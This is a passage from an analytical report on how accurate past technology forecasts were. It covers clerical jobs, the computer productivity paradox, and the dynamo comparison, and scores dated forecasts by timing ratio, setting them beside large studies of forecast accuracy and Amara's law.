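| Bureau, from 1982 | 472,000 | 613,000 in 1995 |
| Leontief and Duchin | 494,000 in 1982 | 404,000 in 1995 |
| Roessner | about 411,000 in 1980 | about 290,000 in 2000 |
| Bureau, from 1988 | 522,000 | 546,000 in 2000 |

Banks employed 555,000 tellers in 2000. Both studies that focused on technology expected a fall, and the Bureau's 1982 projection was too high because it assumed that the growth of banking would affect teller numbers far more than cash machines would. Its later projection was close. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each branch, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Teller numbers began a lasting fall only around the end of the 2000s.

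### Why the counts rose before they fell

The Works Progress Administration's researchers compared output with productivity for the whole economy, and the same comparison helps to explain clerical jobs. Office machines reduced the labour that each task took, but they also made the work cheaper, so firms did more of it. In life insurance, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, staff per unit of sales fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1980, but the workforce still grew by 10% because sales rose by 49%. Computers caused some of the growth in sales by making it affordable to bill customers monthly instead of once a year, which let insurers sell to people on lower wages. There was some evidence that the number of support staff in large law firms grew several times faster than the number of lawyers after word processors came in.

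Roessner expected the volume of clerical work in banking to rise by 82% between 1980 and 2000, and the time needed for each unit of work to fall by 59%, which would have left about three quarters of the jobs. He assumed that the time savings would not raise demand further by lowering prices. He also expected speech recognition to be in widespread use by 1992, and programs that wrote their own software to be available by 1998.

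American clerical employment began to fall soon after 2000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, there were about 22.9 million office and administrative support jobs in 2000 and 21.5 million in 2010. The Office of Technology Assessment had correctly said in 1985 that an "absolute reduction" in clerical jobs was highly likely, but the decline came only after another fifteen years of growth.

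Paper and cheques followed a similar course for a somewhat different reason. Computers first made them cheaper to produce or process, and people used more of them. Use fell once an electronic substitute worked for both the sender and the receiver. The table scores the four forecasts. Each horizon runs from the year of the forecast.

| Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
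| Far fewer middle managers in the 1980s | About 27 years | Total number of managers still rising | more than 2.5 |
| Electronic payments replace cheques by the early 1980s | 11 to 16 years | Cheques down to half their peak in 2009 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Business paper use declining by 1980 | 5 years | Decline from about 2000 | about 5 |
| Fewer clerical workers in 1995 than in 1982 | 11 years | Still more than in 1982 by 2010 | more than 2.3 |

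The cheque forecast has a range because it could date from any time between about 1965 and 1970. The ratio makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because cheques at half their peak volume are still far from replaced. The first and last rows are less certain than the other two, because the official counts mix middle managers with other managers and the definition of clerical work changed several times.

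In the 1980s the critics of these forecasts had the better evidence. Calvert could point to rising paper use, and Hunt and Hunt to a long rise in clerical employment. But these increases did not show that the technology would never reduce either one, and within about fifteen years the use of cheques and paper and the number of clerical jobs had all peaked. Hunt and Hunt avoided this mistake by limiting their claims. They expected clerical jobs to grow more slowly than before, and they thought even ten-year projections of occupations stretched forecasters' abilities, so they offered no view beyond that.

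## When computers would raise productivity, 1987 to 2010

Labour productivity is output per hour of work, adjusted for inflation. When it grows faster, wages can rise faster without pushing up prices. By the late 1980s most American clerical workers used a computer, yet national productivity growth had slowed. Output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

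In July 1987 Robert Solow, a member of the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote a sentence that economists still repeat: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It appeared in *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), his review of a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable machines had revolutionized manufacturing, but wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a "cop-out", because growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. He did not predict whether the gains would ever come, but other economists soon did.

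### Rival explanations

Some economists thought official statistics failed to capture the productivity gains from computers, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Paul David, who reviews the debate in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), thought the gains would be large but slow to arrive. Each explanation implied a different path for the official productivity figures.

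If the statistics were at fault, official growth could stay slow indefinitely while people became better off. David gives the example of airlines that began taking telephone bookings around the clock, which helped customers but added nothing to measured output. Later revisions partly support this view. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the figures available to economists each January. In January 1997, the estimated growth in output per hour from 1990 to 1996 was 0.9% a year. By January 2004, the estimate for the same seven years was 1.6%. Even the revised rate was less than half the rate from 1948 to 1973, so better statistics explained only part of the slowdown.

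Computers may also have been too small a part of the economy to affect growth much, which is the first explanation in Triplett (1999), *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. A type of capital adds to economic growth roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of national income. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year between 1987 and 1993 and earned 0.9% of national income, so it added about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. Software grew by 15% a year and earned 0.7%, which added another 0.11 points. On this view, computers would add little to growth for as long as they remained a small part of the economy.

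Economists still disagreed when productivity growth began to pick up. In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the country was living through "perhaps once-in-a-century events". A year later Alan Blinder, until recently his vice-chairman, and Richard Quandt wrote in "Waiting for Godot" that Americans might be "condemned to an extended period of transition". None of the three gave a date for the productivity gains.

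### The computer and the dynamo

In 1990, David made the best-known argument that productivity gains from computers would be delayed, comparing the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Both are general purpose technologies, which many industries can use but which deliver their full benefits only after firms have changed their buildings, skills and organization. Firms partway through the change often pay for two systems at once. Factories in the 1890s used electric motors to turn the old shafts, and many personal computers in 1980s offices served as terminals for a mainframe, which took only a fraction of their power.

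David also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology makes its largest contribution to productivity growth only after it is more than halfway diffused. He dated that point for electric motors in American factories to the 1920s, a little later than the horsepower figures suggest, and factory productivity surged in the same decade.

David gave no date for when computers would raise productivity, but his comparison with electricity implies one. He judged that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electricity had in American factories at the start of the century. Factory productivity took off after 1919, about nineteen years later, and the same interval would put the gains from computers around 2007. Counting from the first commercial products gives 2008, because factory productivity took off thirty-seven years after Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882,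 and the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971.

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. A reader in 1990 who assumed that computers would follow the dynamo's timeline exactly would have expected to wait about seventeen years for this. The actual wait was five or six years, for a timing ratio of about 0.3.

The halfway rule is more accurate when we apply it to the rate at which computers themselves spread. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. David's extrapolation puts the share at just under 38% in 1997, and at that pace it would have passed half in about 1999. The productivity upturn had begun a few years earlier, so the rule missed by a fairly small margin. But David published this estimate after the upturn had begun, so it is a test of his theory rather than a forecast.

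He objected to people who treated the comparison as a prediction. He thought it showed only that 1990 was too early to be disappointed with computers, and he considered nothing about their future spread "foreordained". He was right that it was too early, but he was slow to recognize the payoff when it came. In January 2000 he still wrote that the future "may well bring a strong resurgence" of productivity growth, and David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, described signs of a "future phase" of faster growth.

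The parallel was also a poor guide to how long the gains would last. Factory productivity grew quickly for more than thirty years after 1919, but the gains from computers lasted about ten years. Brookings' *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2016) describes rapid gains from 1995 to 2004, especially among makers of durable goods, and a slowdown across the economy from 2005 to 2015.

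### Was the parallel a good one?

Triplett thought the dynamo was a poor guide to computers, because the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electricity. David replied with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electric power from 1899 to 1948. But David also looked at 1892 to 1902, when electricity was about as new as computers were in Sichel's period, and found that its price fell by only 1.3% a year. The fall reached 10% a year only between 1912 and 1920. This supports Triplett's objection more than David allowed, since cheaper equipment spreads sooner, and computers did raise productivity sooner than the dynamo's history implied.

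David also compared the spread of motors and computers. The share of factory horsepower from motors that drove tools and machinery on the factory floor grew 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of equipment services grew 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the computer series allows for improvements in quality and the motor series only counts horsepower. David warned that such resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidences.

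Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argued that people had expected too much of computers too soon. He estimated how much steam, electricity and computers had each added to growth, and found that steam had been even slower to raise it.

| Technology | Place and period | Added to yearly growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.008 |
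| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.012 |
| Steam, including railways | Britain, 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Computers, software and communications | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computers, software and communications | United States, 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| Computers, software and communications | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam took more than sixty years after James Watt invented his improved engine in 1769 to make a noticeable difference to British growth, and most of that difference came from railways. By contrast, computers and related equipment were already adding more to growth when Solow made his remark than electricity had in its early decades.

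The comparison slightly favors computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody had done the same for steam engines or motors. Crafts estimated that removing the adjustment would lower the computer figures by a little under 0.2 points, leaving them close to electricity's and far above steam's. The steam figures also leave out the improvements that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts added all the efficiency gains in cotton, wool and iron, another 0.22 points a year, and steam still contributed less than computers did before 1995.

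Crafts explains the slow start better than the later acceleration. Between the early and late 1990s, computer hardware's share of national income rose only from 1.4% to 1.8%, but the growth rate of the hardware stock roughly doubled, from 17.5% to 35.9% a year. Multiplying the share by the growth rate, as Sichel did, shows that hardware's contribution to annual output growth rose from about 0.25 to 0.65 percentage points. Anyone who expected the contribution to stay small because the share was small would have missed this increase.

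About 0.5 of the 1.86 points came from faster progress in making computers and chips, rather than from using them. Greater efficiency in the rest of the economy contributed 0.51 points a year to growth before 1995 and 1.13 afterwards. Firms that reorganized their work around computers, as David's theory requires, probably account for some of this increase. Crafts noted that nobody had managed to measure how much, and that an ordinary boom may explain part of the increase.

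### Ten-year forecasts

Once productivity growth had picked up, forecasters had to decide how long the faster growth would last. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, has to make this judgment every January for its long-range budget projections. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks several dozen economists for a long-run forecast once a year. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* define this as average growth over the current year and the next nine.

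The table compares their forecasts with those of well-known academics. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University estimated the underlying trend without fixing a ten-year period. Dale Jorgenson of Harvard, with Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, made ten-year projections, but for a slightly broader measure of the economy. The bottom row shows official figures for output per hour in private business outside farming.

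| Forecast of yearly growth | Around 1995 | Around 2000 | Around 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% (in 2004) |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, median | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Gordon | – | 2.25% | 2.5% (in 2003) |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh | – | 2.2% (in 2002) | 2.6% (in 2004) |
| Actual growth over the ten years | about 2.9% | about 2.7% | about 1.5% |

These are forecasts of a rate, not a date, so the error in percentage points is a better score than a timing ratio. In 1995, forecasters expected output per hour to rise by about 15% in ten years. It rose by about a third, so their forecast of annual growth was too low by about one and a half points. In 2005, forecasters expected a ten-year rise of about 27%, but the actual rise was about 16%, so their forecast of annual growth was too high by nearly one point.

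The productivity forecasts made in 2000 were fairly accurate for the decade as a whole, partly by luck. Productivity growth averaged about 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2004 and about 2% over the next five years. Forecasters underestimated growth in the first half of the decade and overestimated it in the second, and the errors mostly cancelled.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh gave a range of 1.3% to 2.9% with their 2002 projection, which would have covered all three outcomes in the bottom row. The range reflected what anyone knew more fairly than a single figure, but it was too wide for Congress to tell from it whether the boom would continue.

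Forecasters were most optimistic just as the productivity boom was ending. In early 2005 *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the federal budget, forecast that productivity growth would slow from its "torrid pace" but stay strong over the next decade. A year later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *A Rebound Is Expected in the First Quarter* (2006), professional forecasters had lowered their ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth only from 2.50% to 2.44%.

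Some people who had doubted the boom had changed their minds by then. Gordon had argued that productivity was not accelerating in nearly nine tenths of the economy, but he raised his estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

CBO had also been cautious. Arnold explains in *CBO's Revised Method for Estimating and Projecting Potential TFP* that since 2000 it had assumed much of the late-1990s acceleration was temporary, and had treated progress in making computers separately from the rest of the economy. In January 2005 it dropped this adjustment and raised its estimate of trend growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by about a tenth of a percentage point to 1.3% a year. For the still faster growth since 2001, CBO chose a "middle ground", assuming that productivity had risen permanently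 to a higher level but would return to its earlier rate of growth. This forecast was more cautious than most, but still too high.

### Why forecasters noticed late

Edge and colleagues found that productivity growth usually varied from year to year by about as much as its long-run rate changed in the early 1970s and mid-1990s. A forecaster can therefore learn very little about the long-run rate from one or two good years.

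The first figures were also too low. In January 1997, official data put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%. That estimate rose to 1.3% a year later and to 2.5% by January 1999. The data available to forecasters in 1997 therefore showed no acceleration. In late 1999, statisticians published a change in how they measured national output, which raised the figures for many past years, and the survey's ten-year forecast rose from about 1.6% to 2.4% in a single year.

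But later revisions lowered the estimates of productivity growth. Using the data available in January 2000, CBO calculated that total factor productivity had grown by 1.7% a year from 1995 to 1999. With the data available five years later, the figure was 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for the two decades before. The revisions had removed about half of the acceleration that people were trying to explain in 2000.

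Forecasters also relied heavily on past averages. Blinder's 1997 estimate of the trend, 1.1% a year, matched the average of the previous twenty-three years. In July 1999 the CBO still called the economy's recent behaviour "atypical" and expected growth to slow. The St. Louis Fed's *The Economic Outlook for 2000* (2000) noted that most forecasters had regularly underestimated economic growth over the previous four years.

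Edge and colleagues showed that a simple rule reproduces this behaviour. Each year, a forecaster compares the latest growth figure with the existing estimate of the trend and moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

This rule is a basic form of the Kalman filter, a method engineers use to separate a signal from noise. Edge and colleagues set λ at 0.115 for yearly data, based on earlier statistical work. Suppose the true trend jumps from 1.5% to 2.5% and growth then stays at exactly 2.5%. The estimate reaches 1.6% after one year, makes half of the full rise in a little under six years, and makes about 70% of it in ten. The boom that began in the mid-1990s lasted about ten years, so anyone following the rule would have adopted most of the new rate only as the boom was ending.

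When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the data available at each date, it gave a trend of 1.3% in 1995, 1.0% in 1997, 1.9% in 2000 and 2.6% in 2004. The survey's average forecasts were slightly higher in most years, but they rose and fell at the same times, including small dips in 1997 and 2002. The rule uses only past productivity figures, so the resemblance suggests that forecasters' views about computers and the new economy had little effect on their forecasts. With the revised data, the rule no longer matched the forecasts, which confirms how much the early errors in the statistics mattered.

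Forecasters had been just as slow to recognize the change in the 1970s, when productivity growth slowed. The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run growth at 2.8% a year in 1970. It cut the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, six years after the slowdown began.

The evidence does not show that forecasters should react faster. Edge and colleagues also tried a λ of 0.22, which nearly doubles the speed of learning. In January 2004 this rule gave a trend of 3.2%, more than twice the actual rate over the next ten years and worse than any forecast in the table. A forecaster who learns quickly catches a real change sooner, but also more often mistakes a few good years for a lasting change.

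The rule is also limited because, whatever the value of λ, it uses today's estimate as the forecast for every future year, so it can reflect a change in trend only after the change has happened. In early 2006 *Analytical Perspectives* still described recent productivity gains as "remarkably strong". By 2018 the forecasts reflected the slowdown, and a writer for the Cato Institute complained that CBO had simply extended ten "dismal" years of productivity growth into the next ten.

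## What the cases and the large scoring studies show together

The seven cases contain twenty forecasts that stated or clearly implied a number of years and that we can compare with a measured outcome. The table leaves out forecasts of a level or a rate, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections and the ten-year productivity forecasts, because they have no timing ratio. It also leaves out Engels's guesses about trade and Parliament, and includes only one of Simon's three similar forecasts from 1960. Two forecasts appear twice because their wording could mean either arrival or diffusion.

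| Kind | Forecaster and year | What was to happen | Forecast, years | Actual, years | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The Spectator, 1878 | Public supply of electric light | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Arrival | Wiener, 1950 | Automatic machines in factories | 10–20 | 11 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Arrival | Simon, 1957 | A computer as chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Arrival | Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 20 | more than 66 | more than 3.3 |
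| Diffusion | The Spectator, 1878 | Electric light in half of British homes | 2 | about 57 | about 28 |
| Diffusion | Soviet planners, 1920 | Fourfold rise in electricity output | 10–15 | 11 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Diffusion | Berry, 1936 | Machines picking half of American cotton | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Diffusion | Arkansas experts, 1950 | Machines picking 10% of the state's cotton | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Diffusion | Wiener, 1950 | A tenth of machine tools automatic | 10–20 | almost 40 | 2–4 |
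| Diffusion | Banking experts, late 1960s | Electronic payments replacing cheques | 11–16 | 39–44 | 2.8–3.5 |
| Diffusion | Pake, 1975 | Screens and keyboards on office desks | 20 | about 20 | about 1 |
| Diffusion | Giuliano, 1975 | Business paper use falling | 5 | about 25 | about 5 |
| Displacement and adjustment | Engels, 1845 | Workers' revolution | 7–8 | more than 181 | more than 22 |
| Displacement and adjustment | Technocracy magazine, 1933 | Thirty million unemployed | 1 | more than 93 | more than 90 |
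| Displacement and adjustment | Hopkins, 1941 | Another 10% fall in farm jobs | 27 | about 5 | about 0.2 |
| Displacement and adjustment | Wiener, 1949 | Unemployment crisis | 10–20 | more than 77 | more than 3.8 |
| Displacement and adjustment | Leavitt and Whisler, 1958 | Far fewer middle managers | about 27 | more than 68 | more than 2.5 |
| Displacement and adjustment | Leontief and Duchin, 1984 | Fewer clerical workers than in 1982 | 11 | more than 26 | more than 2.3 |
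| Payoff | Keynes, 1930 | Living standards four times as high | 100 | less than 96 | below 1 |
| Payoff | Keynes, 1930 | Fifteen-hour week | 100 | about 300 at the present pace | about 3 |
| Payoff | Keynes, 1930 | Factory work with a quarter of the labour | about 25 | about 45 | 1.8 |
| Payoff | David's parallel with electricity, 1990 | Faster productivity growth from computers | 17 | 5–6 | 0.3 |

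Fifteen of the 22 events came later than forecast or still have not happened. Four came clearly earlier, and three were about on time. If we take the midpoint where a forecaster gave a range, the median timing ratio is between 2.6 and 3, depending on how late the unfulfilled forecasts turn out to be. The ratios run from 0.2 to more than 90.

The medians for arrival and diffusion are both a little under 3. The median for displacement is above 3 and the median for payoff is below 1.4, but each group has only four to eight entries, and three of the four payoff entries come from one essay by Keynes. The two lowest ratios are the least certain, because neither Hopkins nor David made a dated forecast.

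The median ratio of actual to predicted time is almost 5 for forecasts of ten years or less and a little over 2 for longer ones. This is partly because the same delay produces a larger ratio on a shorter forecast. A ten-year delay gives a ratio of 3 on a five-year forecast and 1.5 on a twenty-year one.

No forecaster in the seven cases estimated how long the adjustment period would last. Ricardo and Keynes both expected the trouble to pass but did not say when. People who predicted a crisis gave dates more often, so the table tests their warnings but cannot test predictions that the trouble would pass.

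### Studies that scored many forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

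In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list and found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright argues that computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

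Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimates that about 45% came true and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He allows that they may have meant only that each innovation was likely, in which case they were still overconfident, but less so.

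Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that long-range forecasts did much worse than short-range ones. The success rate was 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when.

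The same group of analysts later checked a larger sample. They extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-term forecasts again did better than long-term ones. The analysts tried to build a model to predict which forecasts succeed, but the attributes they had recorded, such as method and subject, did not explain enough of the variation.

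Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same approach to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, about economics and population as well as technology. About 35% succeeded. The success rate hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked: it was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. Technology forecasts did slightly better than average, at 37%, so the 14% that Fye's team found may reflect their sample more than long-range forecasting in general.

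Kott and Perconti got a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1990 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to judge their accuracy. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Both worked for the Army's research laboratory, which uses such forecasts to plan its spending, and they concluded that long-range forecasts are accurate enough for that purpose.

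### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The studies differ in what they count as a success at least as much as in the forecasts they cover.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Good average rating from eight judges | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Date within 30% of the forecast length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
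| Mullins | 435, of ten years or more | Date within 30% of the forecast length | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | Available somewhere by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

The 30% rule is the strictest about timing. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, that is, if the timing ratio is between 0.7 and 1.3. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event has to fall inside it. By this rule, four of the 22 entries from the seven cases succeed, or 18%. A fifth entry would succeed if we judged Keynes on whether living standards are within his range of four to eight times the old level.

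Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a finished version had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any country. They wanted to measure technical progress separately from military need, so their rule considers only whether a technology had arrived. Wiener's 1950 forecast of automatic machine tools would easily pass, since firms were selling such tools by the late 1950s, but it would fail if a tenth of all machine tools had to be automatic. The scientists who scored the forecasts also gave partial credit, and Kott and Perconti had removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" before showing them the statements.

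Counting a forecast as correct whenever the thing exists by the deadline rewards unambitious forecasts. A 1964 report from the think tank RAND predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although, as Mullins points out, the bazooka had been in use since 1942. One way to judge how difficult a set of forecasts was is to compare it with guesswork. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better. Expert panels succeeded only 17% of the time, and the test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so it doesn't support that conclusion for panels. The panels' result is also weak evidence against panels in general, because nearly all their forecasts came from the RAND report.

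Judges using different rules can give the same forecasts very different scores. Albright's panel scored Kahn and Wiener's book at about 45%, while Mullins, who checked a different selection of its claims, scored it at 12 out of 32. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, but the programmer Dan Luu checked the list and put the figure at 7%. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells came at least partly true. Counting partly true predictions probably accounts for much of that figure.

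Surveys of experts that the Japanese government has run since about 1970 show how much the scoring rule matters, even for the same predictions. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives results for five surveys, each about twenty years after the experts answered. Between 10% and 28% of the predicted developments had fully happened, and the share was lower in each later survey. Counting partial successes raises the range to 64% to 84%.

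### Five suspected biases

Writers often attribute the errors in old forecasts to a few recurring mistakes. The cases and the scoring studies support some of these explanations better than others.

The cases suggest that forecasters expect technologies to arrive sooner than they do. Edison's first power station took twice as long as The Spectator had suggested, and a computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon had said. Berry predicted that machines would be harvesting much of the cotton crop within five years, but the cotton picker went on sale twelve years after his prediction. *Futurism’s Track Record*, a blog post based on impressions rather than data, similarly describes futurists as good at seeing what will be possible but too optimistic about when. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also describes forecasts as generally too optimistic, but gives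 mobile phones and computers as exceptions.

Fye and colleagues and Mullins, however, both found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This result has a serious weakness, because researchers can measure an error in years only if the event has happened. In Mullins's 2018 study, the event had happened for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Some of the other 187 predicted that a condition would persist, so they could not be late, but many must have been forecasts of events that had not yet happened. The study also excluded as outliers twelve events that came more than 23 years late. Fye's team probably faced the same problem, since Mullins reused tests developed in the earlier work. The finding therefore applies only to events that happened, and it leaves out the longest delays.

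There is less support for the idea that forecasters underestimate how fast technologies spread once they arrive. International Harvester's market researchers greatly underestimated demand for cotton pickers, and Hopkins, writing when tractors were already common, underestimated how fast farms would shed labour. Forecasts about the office usually erred the other way, since cheques and paper lasted decades longer than expected. A grower could buy a cotton picker without waiting for neighbours to buy one, although gins and seed had to change too. Electronic payment needed shops, banks and customers to change together. Forecasters seem to underestimate the speed of adoption when each buyer gains separately, and to overestimate it when the gain depends on what others do, but this pattern is based on only a handful of examples.

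In most of the cases, forecasters extended a recent trend past the point where it ended. Engels assumed that wages would stay flat, the Technocrats that unemployment would keep rising, and the economists of 2005 that the productivity boom would last. The errors went in both directions, since the economists of 1995 had assumed that slow growth would continue, just before it picked up. Luu found the same fault in the futurist Alvin Toffler, who often declared a trend important just before it stopped.

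But extending trends was also one of the most successful methods in the scoring studies. In Mullins's 2018 study, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 30% for imagined scenarios and 16% for expert panels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also relied mainly on trends for its accurate projection of total jobs in 1975. The method's successes and failures are consistent if turning points are rare. Someone who always extends the trend will be about right in most periods and wrong at every turn, and people remember the turns. The few forecasters who did better at a turn, such as Duncan on electric motors and Inman on cotton, named a condition to watch for instead of a date.

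Another common mistake was to treat the amount of work as fixed, so that every hour a machine saved meant an hour of lost employment. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would create no lasting new work, and Leavitt and Whisler assumed that firms would handle about the same amount of information as before. Both therefore expected jobs to fall, but the numbers of clerks and managers kept growing. None of the scoring studies tests this mistake directly; the nearest evidence is that Wise found the effects of technologies harder to predict than the technologies themselves, and that economic forecasts did worst in the 2018 study. The opposite assumption, that more work will always appear, has also been wrong. Farm output grew too slowly after the war to keep farm workers employed, and clerical jobs began to fall after 2000.

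Motives are the hardest explanation to test. Some promoters promised too much, as the Rust brothers did with their cotton picker, but the Remington Rand executive played down the speed of change to an audience that had just heard a warning about job losses. A seller has reason to promise speed to investors and customers, and to deny it to workers who fear for their jobs. Reuther and Johnston both warned of harm. Reuther represented workers who could lose their jobs, but Johnston managed a plantation that could gain from the cotton picker, and Johnston's warning about tenants proved right. A forecaster's motive can suggest the direction of an error, but these cases don't show how much to correct for it. Some forecasters also had little reason to be careful. According to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), nobody seems to have made a concrete plan to check the results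 of many long-range exercises.

### Amara's law

The best-known summary of these errors is Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a research group in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that it is unclear when Amara said it, and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar maxim in a 1965 book. The version he quoted is easier to test because it specifies the periods, comparing what people can do in one year with what they can do in five or ten.

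Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes both errors to forecasters focusing on the technology instead of the economy around it. Early forecasts leave out obstacles such as purchasing rules, training and incompatible systems, so the effects arrive later than predicted. Long-range forecasts leave out what happens when thousands of firms overcome those obstacles and build on each other's results. The essay illustrates this with examples such as digital music, which first threw the industry into conflict over piracy and later led to subscription streaming, but it doesn't test the explanation.

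The same pattern can arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose a technology will reach half of its eventual users in twenty years, and will take twenty years to grow from 10% to 90% of them. A forecaster who gets the halfway date right but assumes steady growth will expect 25% use after ten years, when the true figure is 10%, and 75% after thirty years, when the true figure is 90%.

Amara's law fits the cotton picker well. Berry expected the machine too soon, and ten years later its manufacturer greatly underestimated how many it would sell. The law also fits paper and cheques, since the forecasts of the 1970s were too early and the sceptics of the 1980s were right for only another fifteen years or so. But in both examples the two errors came from different people, so the law can hold for a whole society even if no single forecaster makes both mistakes.

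The dated forecasts support only the first half of the law. In seven of the eight forecasts of ten years or less, the predicted change came late, as the law implies. If people generally underestimated the long run, the change should have come early in most of the fourteen longer forecasts, but it clearly did in only three, and in eight it came late. Simon also expected average family income after 2000 to be more than double what it turned out to be.

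This evidence is not quite a fair test of the second half of the law, because the law concerns the size of effects, and a table of forecasts leaves out effects that nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of forecasting studies, including their own, because such studies score only the technologies that people predicted. The law also includes no definition of when the short run ends, so someone who wants it to be true can always call a disappointing decade the short run.

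### Forecasts chosen by memory

The most serious objection to the evidence from the seven cases is that it consists of forecasts people remember, and people remember spectacular failures best. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about the debate over long-range forecasting, in which each side lists a few examples that suit it. Here the selection happened twice, since someone had to remember the episode and then the particular forecast.

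The scoring studies partly avoid this problem, because researchers chose documents and then extracted as many checkable forecasts as they could, including the dull ones. Failure was common in these studies too. About two thirds of the long-range forecasts in the 2018 study missed their dates by more than the allowed 30%. The study by Wise is especially useful because it covers the years of factory electrification and the Technocrats, and fewer than half of the predictions it scored came true. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by results, and found that all of them had poor records. He then had to pick better forecasters from memory, which he warns could bias the comparison.

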